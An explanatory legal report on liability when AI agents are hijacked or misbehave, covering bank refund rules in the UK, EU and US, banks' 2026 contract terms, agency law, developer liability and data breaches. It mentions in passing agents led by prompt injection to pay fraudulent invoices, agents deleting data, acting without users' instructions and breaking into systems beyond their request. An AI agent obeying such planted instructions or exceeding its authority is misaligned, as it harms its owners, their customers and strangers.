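A larger company has fewer options because it falls outside the APP scheme and can agree to waive some of the rules on unauthorised payments. It might still have a claim under ordinary banking law. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must generally follow a customer's clear instruction, even if a fraudster tricked the customer into giving it. But if the bank has reasonable grounds to think that an agent is defrauding the customer, it must check before it pays. The court had human agents in mind, and a bank often has no reason to suspect a hijacked AI agent.

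### EU rules depend more heavily on consent

Most of the British rules on unauthorised payments come from the EU's current law, the second Payment Services Directive. The directive has a similar consent test and a limit of €50 instead of £35. It protects consumers more than businesses, although a country may give very small businesses the same protection as consumers.

The directive has no general refund scheme for people who are tricked into paying fraudsters. So an owner in Germany or France who consented to the payment has no equivalent of the UK's second route unless national law or the bank's own policy provides one.

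A separate EU regulation on instant payments has required banks in the euro area to check payees' names since October 2025. If a bank fails to do this properly and the money goes to the wrong person as a result, the bank may have to refund the payer. The regulation doesn't entitle the payer to a refund if the bank gives a correct warning and the agent ignores it.

EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on a replacement for the directive in November 2025. It includes refunds for consumers deceived by fraudsters posing as their bank. That wouldn't cover the invoice, because the payer is a business and the fraudster posed as a supplier. According to the European Parliament's announcement, a payment would also count as unauthorised if a fraudster initiated or altered it. An owner could argue that the hidden instructions altered the payment. But banks get well over a year to prepare after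 the new regulation enters into force, so the directive still governs a theft in 2026.

### Who initiated a transfer from an American consumer's account?

Suppose an American's personal agent pays a fake household bill from a checking account. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects the consumer through rules called Regulation E, under which a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The bank must prove that the consumer authorised the transfer.

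Regulation E has a large exception for consumers who give someone a card, a code or another means of access. Transfers by that person generally count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this even when the person goes beyond what the consumer allowed. For example, someone who lends a nephew a debit card to buy groceries is liable if the nephew buys a television.

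The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, argues that the usual limit on consumers' liability may therefore not apply to agents. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warned that AI agents could instead "dramatically increase" banks' liability under the same law. Both outcomes are possible because liability depends on who initiated the transfer.

If the consumer initiated the payment, using the agent as a tool, the payment was authorised. If the company running the agent initiated it, Regulation E's exception for a person to whom the consumer gave access probably applies, because the regulation's definition of a person includes companies and the consumer gave this one the login. Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* asks whether an AI agent is itself a "person" for this purpose. Software doesn't fit the definition, but the bank can avoid that question by arguing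 that the consumer gave the login to the company.

The consumer's best argument is that the fraudster initiated the transfer and used the agent to carry it out. The consumer never gave the fraudster access, and the commentary to Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtained a card or code through fraud. The argument is weaker here because the fraudster never obtained the login. The closest comparison may be a payment that a scammer talks a consumer into sending, which Regulation E generally doesn't cover.

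The result could depend on how the agent runs. Someone who uses OpenClaw on their own computer may not have given their password to another person or company, so the exception is harder to apply. But the bank can more easily argue that the consumer made the payment with their own software.

A consumer who stops using an agent should tell the bank, because the exception ends when the bank receives that notice. Disconnecting the agent in the app may not be enough.

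### Credit cards and disputes over purchases

Regulation Z also protects US credit card holders by limiting their liability for unauthorised use to $50. That limit applies to most business cards too. But a charge isn't unauthorised if the person using the card had apparent authority, which means that the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable for others to believe that person was authorised. A shop that receives the right card number from the owner's usual agent has a good argument that the agent had apparent authority.

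A consumer can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, whoever authorised it. If a personal agent pays one of the fake shops that copied Russell & Bromley, the cardholder can ask for a refund without arguing about what the agent was allowed to do. A credit card is therefore much safer than a bank transfer for an agent that buys from unfamiliar shops.

The charge for the attacker's hidden gift card, described earlier, is harder to dispute because the owner approved the total and the shop delivered the whole basket. If an agent buys the wrong shoes by mistake, the owner's claim is even weaker, because an honest seller delivered what the agent ordered. The owner may then have to rely on the shop's returns policy, especially if a signed mandate covers the item.

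In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 can make the credit card company responsible for a seller's breach of contract or false statements. It covers items priced at more than £100 and up to £30,000. A claim can fail if another company is between the card company and the seller, as may happen when an agent pays through a separate wallet.

When a card dispute succeeds, the seller often pays rather than the bank. Evotek expects agents to increase the number of disputes, partly because an agent might use the bank's dispute system without first asking the seller to fix the problem.

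### Why a US business would probably lose the money

If an American firm's agent paid the fraudulent invoice from a business bank account, Regulation E wouldn't apply. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted, covers most such transfers.

The bank and the firm usually agree on a security procedure, such as a login and a code. Under Article 4A, the firm can be bound by a payment order it never authorised if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith. A hijacked agent uses the firm's real login, so its order would normally pass the security procedure.

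The firm can avoid the loss if it proves that the order didn't come from anyone it had entrusted with payments, or from anyone who got into its payment systems or obtained the necessary security information from a source the firm controlled. It doesn't matter whether the firm was careless. This would be very hard to prove in the invoice case, because the fraudster succeeded through the firm's own agent. A mismatch between the payee's name and the account number wouldn't necessarily help either, because a bank that doesn't know about the mismatch can rely on the number alone.

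A firm can strengthen its position before any fraud occurs by giving its bank a written instruction to pay only approved accounts. If the bank accepts that restriction, it generally can't hold the firm to an unauthorised order that violated it. An agreed list of approved payees can therefore support a refund claim as well as block a theft.

### How the refund rules compare

The table gives the main limits. Some have further exceptions, and a country or a bank may offer more.

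| Rules | Main condition for a refund | What an honest owner may still lose | Time limits | The fake invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, unauthorised payments | The owner didn't consent | Up to £35, or everything after gross negligence | Report without undue delay and within 13 months. Refund by the next business day | Uncertain, but stronger if the agent could pay only verified accounts |
| UK, APP fraud | A fraudster deceived the payer into sending a UK bank transfer | Up to £100, plus anything above the claim limit | Claim within 13 months of the last payment. Refund usually within five business days | Uncertain, because the fraudster deceived software |
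| EU, current directive | The owner didn't consent | Up to €50, or everything after gross negligence | Report without undue delay and within 13 months. Refund by the next business day | Probably no refund if the owner's consent covered the agent's choice |
| US, personal bank account | Someone without authority initiated the transfer | $50 if the owner reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days, otherwise up to $500. No limit on later transfers if the owner misses the 60-day deadline | Report within 60 days of the statement. The bank investigates within ten business days, or usually 45 days if it credits the money meanwhile | Doesn't cover a business account. A consumer who shared a login may get nothing |
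| US, credit card | The user had no authority, or a consumer's goods never arrived | Up to $50 of unauthorised use | Dispute a billing error within 60 days of the statement. The bank resolves it within two billing cycles and at most 90 days | Depends on whether the agent had apparent authority |
| US, business bank account | The order was unauthorised, and the bank's security procedure doesn't bind the firm | Nothing if the claim succeeds, everything if it fails | Object within one year, or within at most 90 days to keep a claim to interest | Probably no refund |

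### What banks did in the autumn of 2026

On 22 September 2026, six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, warned that shopping with AI agents could increase scams, fraud and data breaches (Tuoi Tre News, *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026; Ofonagoro, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*, 2026). The group also published principles for developing the technology. Capital One was also in the group, and financial technology and payment companies were already going ahead without the banks, according to Pizzolato's *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (2026).

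Three weeks later, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on the bank's earnings call that letting in any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", Hong reported. RUSI adds that Dimon urged customers to understand the risks of a "liability transfer". In other words, a customer who connects an agent may take on losses that the bank would otherwise have covered. That fairly describes Regulation E's exception for shared access but leaves out cases where the exception may not apply.

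In *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported that major American banks had found unauthorised agents operating inside customers' accounts. In most cases, the customer had given the agent their login, so "unauthorised" meant that the bank hadn't approved the agent. Some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. One bank executive said it was difficult to tell whether a user had authorised an agent or the agent had gone rogue.

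That difficulty also weakens the report's most alarming claim, because a bank that can't see what the customer asked for can't easily know that an agent acted independently. Mills relied on unnamed sources and didn't say how many accounts were involved or how much money was lost. Those sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, but the bank denied having observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". The denial could be true even if customers' own agents had been logging in. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* quotes Mills as saying that many of the cases would just be customers sharing a username or password against their bank's terms.

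In November, several banks changed those terms. Citibank made customers responsible for everything their agents do, even if someone hacks the agent, according to the Korean news article *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). PNC restricted transfers and payments by AI systems it hadn't approved, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026).

Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. The bank's notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, says it "may" treat a request from an AI tool as the customer's own. The agreement itself goes further and deems an agent's instructions "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", according to Faisal (2026) in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, and it also covers business banking. The Korea Daily reports that customers are liable even if the agent misunderstands them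 or exceeds its limits, unless a consumer protection law provides otherwise.

Brokers have taken a similar position. Customers who let an agent trade at Robinhood accept "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Robinhood does provide hard spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off.

### Can a bank's terms take away a refund?

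The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids any agreement that waives the rights it gives consumers. A bank therefore can't deem an unauthorised transfer to be authorised. It also can't raise the limit on a customer's liability because the customer was careless, for example by breaking a rule against sharing passwords.

The new terms may still describe the legal result correctly in many cases. If a consumer gave an agent company their login and the agent sent money to the wrong account, Regulation E's exception may already leave the loss with the consumer, in which case Wells Fargo's clause adds little.

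Citibank's clause on hacked agents looks much weaker. Suppose a thief steals a customer's login from the agent company and uses it to empty the account. The customer gave access to the agent company, not to the thief, so the transfer should count as unauthorised and the limits should apply regardless of the terms. Prompt injection is a less clear case, because the agent that received the login also makes the payment.

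British banks can't use their contracts to weaken the refund rules for consumers or very small businesses either. But the contract sets out how a customer gives consent, so a bank could write that an order from a connected agent counts as the customer's consent. A court or the ombudsman would then have to decide whether that clause only describes a way of consenting or takes away the customer's right to dispute a payment.

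Contract terms matter more for American business accounts. A firm and its bank can't change Article 4A's basic division of losses, but they agree on the security procedure, which largely determines who bears the loss. If the firm accepts its agent's login as sufficient proof that a payment is authorized, it will find it much harder to claim the money back from the bank.

Even an unenforceable clause can save a bank money. Faisal reports that Wells Fargo's agreement describes using an agent as "AT YOUR OWN RISK". A customer who reads that may never ask for a refund that the law entitles them to.

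### Are banks protecting customers or their own deposits?

The banks' case is that the customer gave the login to software that the bank didn't choose and can't inspect, often against the bank's rules. If the bank had to refund every resulting loss, it would be insuring other companies' products without setting their safety standards or receiving a premium. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, has said that AI developers should be responsible for these accidents, according to The Korea Daily.

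Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because many customers leave money in accounts that pay little interest. An agent could compare rates every day and move the money. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that banks could lose up to $170 billion in profit if they failed to adapt to customers managing their finances with AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *McKinsey Says Bank Profits Face Possible $170 Billion AI Hit* (2025). One McKinsey partner gave the example of an agent telling a customer they could save $2,000 a year by moving their money.

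The Business Index's *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026) sets Dimon's warning against McKinsey's estimate that £700 billion could leave low-interest accounts in the UK. In *The AI prompt that could wipe out banks' net interest income*, Abbott likewise argues that agents directly threaten banks' earnings from idle cash. Both McKinsey and Abbott's employer, Accenture, sell advice to banks, so they have a reason to make the threat sound urgent.

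The banks' behaviour fits both motives. Mills reports that most banks let agents read accounts or are moving towards it. A read-only agent can already tell a customer that another bank pays more, so a bank determined to keep its customers uninformed would block that too. But the customer still has to move the money, and many won't bother. Several of the banks are also building their own AI assistants (Colliander, *Bankerna*, 2026), which gives them another reason to keep rivals out.

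Companies without deposits to protect have restricted agents too. Amazon blocked purchases through Meta's Muse, and United Airlines said it would limit ticket purchases by AI, according to The Korea Daily. They may have commercial reasons, but their decisions suggest that protecting deposits isn't the only reason to restrict agents.

A bank's motive for restricting agents is relevant to the remedy, but it doesn't determine whether an agent is safe. If the main concern is fraud, a bank could let agents pay approved accounts within a limit, or check their requests first, as Mercury does. If a bank refused even these options, the risk of fraud would not be enough to explain its refusal.

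### What regulators have said

California is examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shift losses to customers who let agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), published on 8 December. A day earlier, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) described wider interest among regulators in those terms.

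California had already reorganised its consumer regulators, bringing dozens of boards and departments, including some that cover financial services, into a new Business & Consumer Services Agency. In *Ensuring New Technologies Benefit All Californians*, the agency's secretary, Chopra (2026), promised that new technology would benefit everyone in the state but didn't address banks' terms for agents.

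Federal banking agencies have excluded AI agents from their guidance in 2026, while state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect disputes over agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

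California could challenge the banks' contract terms, but it can't change Regulation E's exception for shared access. Only Congress or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, could do that, though a court could interpret the exception differently.

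## Who answers to third parties, the owner or the developer?

A bank refund covers only the account holder's loss. If a microbusiness's hijacked agent pays a fraudster £900 meant for a supplier, the business still owes the supplier £900. An agent can also leak customers' records, agree to a bad deal or break into a stranger's website. The people it harms can seek compensation from the owner, who put the agent to work, or from the developer, who built it.

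The owner is usually easier to sue than the developer. Courts have held firms to information their software gave customers, while a claim against the developer often fails because the loss is purely financial. But an owner who took reasonable care may owe nothing, and then the victim bears the loss.

### Deals that an agent makes for its owner

The supplier in the invoice example has a simple claim, because it only has to show that it delivered and was not paid. The claim gets harder if the thief sent the false invoice from the supplier's hacked email account. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer paid $736,225 for 20 vehicles to a thief who had hacked the selling dealer's email. A US appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which dealer could better have prevented the fraud.

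A seller who wants to enforce an AI agent's order has to connect it to the owner. Agency law, which covers people who act for others, makes this connection through authority. Actual authority covers what the principal, the person who delegates the work, asked for and whatever the agent reasonably takes the request to include. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by the next morning and pays FedEx $150, although other services cost $100 and $75. The boss set no limit, so the assistant probably had authority to spend that much. In a variant from *AI Agents and the Law*, the boss had set a limit of $100, and the assistant owes the extra $50.

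Apparent authority, which can defeat a claim for a credit card refund, also protects outsiders who can't see the principal's instructions. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* describes a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she can sign agreements for the bar. Her word alone wouldn't normally be enough, but the distributor can reasonably believe her because the bar made her its manager. A firm that puts a program in charge of its sales chat arguably gives customers the same kind of reason to believe the program can act for the firm.

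Owners can be bound by the deals their software makes, even though software isn't an agent in this legal sense. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 US states have adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also accepts such contracts if the program's action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind. Both laws predate language models and leave room to argue about whether a hijacked agent's order is attributable to its owner.

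The model law also lets people undo certain mistakes, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a website that gives them no chance to correct the order. This rule covers a person's own mistake in dealing with someone else's program, so an owner whose agent ordered 100 by itself would have trouble using it.

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal, shows how expensive an automated deal can be. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left very few orders in the market. A program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 then sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and the court held that reversing them broke Quoine's contract with B2C2.

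Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 knew the other side was making a mistake. Since a program doesn't know anything, the majority asked what its programmer had known and intended, and found no plan to exploit a mistake. This approach suited B2C2's program, which always responded to the same input in the same way, but it suits a language model much less well because nobody at the developer writes a rule for a particular trade. A court might have to ask what the owner knew when instructing the agent.

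### The gap left by treating an agent as a tool

Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a clerk carelessly deletes a client's files, the client can sue the clerk's firm without showing that it hired or supervised the clerk badly.

If an AI agent deletes the files, the client's route to compensation in the US is less direct. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, requires an agent to be a person or an organisation that can hold rights and duties, and treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Agency law therefore doesn't make a firm automatically liable for harm its program causes, and the client usually has to show that the firm itself was careless.

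The firm might have been careless in giving an untested agent permission to delete files, or in ignoring earlier errors. Principals are already similarly liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising human agents, in addition to any vicarious liability.

But a careful firm could owe the client nothing for an agent's mistake, even though it would have had to pay for the same mistake by a clerk. Firms could then reduce their liability by replacing staff with software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that replacing people with software should not lower anyone's duty of care.

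### Would agency law work for software?

Some scholars want to borrow from agency law. Kolt uses it as a guide to new rules and doesn't claim that it already governs AI agents. Under this approach, a company could be liable for harm an agent causes while acting within the authority the company gave it, and also for carelessness in designing, deploying or supervising the agent.

Kolt warns against applying agency law to AI agents unchanged. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has, so a company could try to escape liability by leaving its agent unsupervised. A human agent with special skills must also meet a higher standard of care. If the same applied to software, a big developer might avoid making specialised agents and leave the work to smaller, less careful companies. Kolt also questions whether liability should stop at foreseeable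 harm when an agent's behaviour is hard to predict.

Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. For instance, a human agent who hides the client's identity can become personally responsible for the contract. That threat doesn't deter software, but a shop's system can reject any order that doesn't identify the buyer. This would prevent some disputes, though it wouldn't determine who pays after a failure.

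Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* proposes applying agency law to AI agents, updating the law over time and creating a new kind of venue for disputes about them.

Critics object that agency law controls people through duties and penalties that software can't respond to. An AI agent has no money to pay the extra $50 for the courier, and it can't fear losing a licence or going to prison. Kolt quotes an argument that giving the agent its own money to protect wouldn't help, because it would create the conflict of interest between agent and principal that agency law is meant to prevent.

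An agent's lack of money is less of a problem for third parties than it might seem. Someone injured by a delivery driver normally wants compensation from the delivery company, and the threat of having to pay can make the company more careful. Software's lack of intentions matters for wrongs such as fraud, which depend on a state of mind. In a case about carelessness, a court could ask whether a reasonable person doing the same job would have acted as the agent did.

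Deciding who the principal is would be harder. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that agency law assumes one agent working for a principal, whereas the user and the companies that train the model, host it and build the application all shape an AI agent's behaviour. If a shopping agent follows its platform's secret preference for a particular seller, a rule that makes the user answer for everything the agent does would hold the wrong party responsible.

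### "The AI did it" is a poor defence

Existing law can often hold the owner liable without settling that debate. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount later. Air Canada then refused the discount because he hadn't applied before the flight. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02 in damages and fees, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

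In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal ruled for Moffatt because the airline, through its chatbot, had carelessly made a false statement on which he reasonably relied. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can be a legal agent. The case is famous for the airline's supposed claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but those words come from the tribunal's description of the airline's argument. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and this chatbot only gave information, but the reasoning would fit an agent that tells a customer the wrong price or cancellation terms.

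In June 2026, a German court similarly held Google liable for its AI search summaries, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). The court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that regulators and insurers are also making businesses bear the cost when their chatbots invent policies.

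Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow.

The California law is narrow partly because the defence it bans hadn't been working. The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no defendant who had succeeded with it. The claimant must still prove every part of the case. Business groups had worried that an early draft would keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, but the final version, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, expressly allows all three. So an owner can't use the fact that the agent acted on its own as a defence, but can still blame the developer or argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened.

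Federal regulators may take the same view. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how a supplier can become directly liable. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday itself, because the employers had allegedly handed part of their hiring decisions to it. The judge treated the company, rather than its software, as a possible agent of the employers. The ruling came early in the case, didn't decide whether anyone had discriminated, and concerned employment law. But its approach avoids the problem of software's legal status, because a supplier is a legal person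 with assets at stake.

### Claims against the developer

A third party usually has no contract with the developer and has to sue for negligence. The claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

Dropping a safeguard can be good evidence of carelessness. Bankr's earlier software, for example, would have blocked the theft from Grok's wallet. Carelessness is harder to prove if the developer used the best protections available and an attack still got through. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework when reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. If it isn't, the main alternative is strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness.

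Juries may be less forgiving than the legal test suggests. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may see an AI system's unexpected behaviour as a foreseeable result of weak safeguards. A developer that knew of a weakness and did not fix it would be especially likely to be held liable.

Even a careless developer may not have to pay for a purely financial loss, meaning one that doesn't result from injury or property damage. American and English courts usually refuse compensation for such losses in negligence claims, partly because one mistake can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. If the car rental firms that lost bookings in the PocketOS deletion sued the developer, they would have to argue that lost data counts as damaged property, or find an exception to the rule. One exception, for careless statements, helped Moffatt,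 but it wouldn't cover a deletion.

US product liability law can let a claimant win without proving carelessness, though a claim about a bad design often still requires proof that a safer one was feasible. This law has the same limit on financial losses, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed. That case concerned a boy's death, so the rule on financial loss didn't block it, but the rule probably would block a claim over an agent that emptied a stranger's account.

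### What the developer's contract leaves the owner

An owner who compensates a third party may want the developer to reimburse part of the payment, but the contract between the owner and the developer usually prevents the owner from recovering much.

OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use limited its liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was higher. If a user who paid $20 a month had to compensate a customer for a $20,000 loss caused by the user's agent, the user could recover at most $240 from OpenAI, or 1.2% of the loss. The terms also required businesses to reimburse OpenAI for third-party claims over their use of the service, so if a customer sued OpenAI and won, the business that owned the agent could have to pay.

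A cap like this doesn't bind the customer, who never agreed to it. The law can also override a cap. In the UK, for instance, a company that excludes liability for financial loss caused by its negligence generally has to show that the exclusion was reasonable. A large firm may be able to negotiate better terms, but a microbusiness normally has to accept the standard ones.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

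The EU has made software developers easier to sue, mainly for harm to private individuals. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems. An older agent may also be covered if an update substantially changes it.

A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and that includes cybersecurity. Courts can order the developer to hand over evidence. They can also presume a defect if the developer refuses, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The developer can't exclude this liability by contract.

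However, the directive excludes most losses that a hijacked agent causes. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Stolen money is a purely financial loss, so it isn't covered, and neither is a leak of private information by itself. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property they use only for work.

The rule for data is stricter still. If an agent permanently deletes someone's family photos, that person can claim the cost of restoring them, but the directive doesn't cover the loss of an inbox they also use for work. It also doesn't compensate a firm in PocketOS's position or the microbusiness with the false invoice.

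It also excludes free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. A volunteer who contributes to an agent like OpenClaw therefore isn't liable as a manufacturer, but a company that builds the same code into a commercial product can be.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove negligence and could have helped with other kinds of loss. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Claims for stolen money therefore still depend on each country's law.

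National law also determines when claimants can use the new product rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt them, and the German government approved its bill in December 2025. If a country is late, a claimant normally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts there would apply the older national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as possible.

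### Does a criminal's attack let everyone else off?

The owner and the developer of a hijacked agent can both argue that the criminal caused the loss. A deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm that follows, but not if the crime is what the careless person should have guarded against.

In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper. A thief walked in and stole jewellery, and an English court made the decorator pay. His carelessness was failing to keep thieves out, so the theft did not excuse him.

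Prompt injection is now a similarly obvious danger. An owner who ignored Circle's warning to keep the wallet and the inbox apart could hardly call the resulting theft unforeseeable. The owner has a better defence if a malicious router or a poisoned model caused the theft, because these are far harder to detect.

The claimant must also show that reasonable care would have prevented the loss. This is fairly easy for an invoice with a changed account number, because a list of approved payees would have blocked the payment. It is much harder if the claimant argues that the developer should have trained the model better, because the same attack might still have worked.

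The victim's relationship with the defendant can also matter. The decorator was working for the householder, but English law imposes no general duty to protect strangers from criminals. A firm's customer therefore has a stronger claim than a stranger who gets a scam email from the firm's hijacked agent. The stranger could reply that the firm created the danger by letting an agent that reads mail from anyone also send mail.

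Under the EU directive, a developer can't reduce its liability to the victim on the grounds that a criminal exploited a defect in its product. This helps claimants significantly, but only for the kinds of damage the directive covers. California's AB 316 has little effect here, because a defendant who blames a hijacker isn't claiming that the AI acted autonomously.

If both the owner and the developer were careless, a court may divide the blame between them. In California, the victim can generally still collect the full financial loss from either one, which helps if the other has gone out of business.

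### When an agent breaks into someone else's system

An agent can do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being guilty of a crime. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional access without authorisation. The UK's Computer Misuse Act also requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. The law doesn't recognise an agent as having intentions, and an owner who only asked it for public spending figures, as in the Medicare breach, didn't intend a break-in.

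The owner's position changes if they tell the agent to get the data by any means, or learn that it is bypassing a block and let it continue. Deliberately not reading the agent's logs might not protect them, because American courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity raised the question of who "accesses" a website when an agent visits it. Perplexity's agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their request and shopped for them. In March 2026 a federal court ordered Perplexity to stop because it had the customers' permission but not Amazon's, PYMNTS reported.

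The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted that order in August. The court found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" Amazon's servers in violation of hacking law, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. It reasoned that the user is the one who accesses the site through the agent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

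The ruling is better for Perplexity than for its users. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) warns in its headline that an agent can't violate hacking law, "But You Might." Someone who asks an agent to buy batteries from their own account is an unlikely defendant. The risk is greater for a user who knows that a site has forbidden the visit and sends the agent anyway. The ruling also concerned a temporary order, so it didn't finally decide the case. It involved an agent that was doing what its users had asked, so it offers little guidance on an agent that breaks in on its own initiative.

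The operator of the damaged system can sue under the hacking law, but a civil claim also requires intent. A negligence claim doesn't, but the operator's main cost may be the investigation, which a court could treat as a purely financial loss, and negligence claims often don't cover those. California's highest court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that interfering with someone's computer isn't trespass unless it damages the computer or impairs how it works, so a trespass claim over an agent that only copied files might fail.

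Several US senators want to close this gap by imposing civil and criminal liability on both makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argue this liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability for users would need limits, because an ordinary owner often can't predict that a request for information will lead to a break-in.

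### What a firm owes customers whose data leaks

A firm can't avoid its data protection duties by blaming its AI agent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, the firm that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for keeping it secure. A developer that handles the data on the firm's behalf has duties of its own, including telling the firm about a breach without undue delay.

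The firm must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the firm must generally tell the affected people too. Accidental leaks count, so these duties can apply when a coding agent posts screenshots of customer records without any attacker involved. If the firm does not know within 72 hours which records the agent exposed, it can send a first report and add details later.

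Customers can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's highest court held that a well-founded fear that personal data will be misused can be enough, and that the organisation has to prove its security was appropriate. The attack alone didn't prove that security was poor, but the organisation wasn't excused just because criminals were responsible. A firm with a hijacked agent would therefore have to justify the access it gave the agent. If the firm and the developer are both responsible for the same damage, the customer can claim the full amount from either.

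American law is more fragmented. Every state requires firms to notify people about certain breaches, but the types of data and the deadlines vary. Since January 2026, California has required firms to notify affected residents within 30 days, with some exceptions. Its privacy law also lets consumers claim at least $107 each, without proving a financial loss, if poor security led to the theft of certain unencrypted data. If an agent leaked such data about 10,000 Californians, the firm could owe at least $1.07 million. Small businesses are often exempt from that law, so their customers may have to prove an actual loss.

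### Who can sue whom

The table covers the main claims. The details depend on the country, and a contract or a special statute can change the result.

| Claimant | Defendant | What the claimant must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier whose money went to a fraudster | Owner | The supplier delivered and the owner hasn't paid it | The supplier's own carelessness, if the thief used its email account |
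| Seller enforcing an agent's order | Owner | The order is attributable to the owner | The owner may show that the seller knew of a mistake or hijacking |
| Customer misled by an agent | Owner | The statement was careless and the customer reasonably relied on it | A clear correction or warning may make reliance unreasonable |
| Person harmed by an agent's mistake | Owner | The owner's carelessness caused the harm | Vicarious liability probably doesn't cover software |
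| Customer whose data leaked, under the GDPR | Owner, developer or both | A breach of data protection law caused financial loss or distress | Proof of damage |
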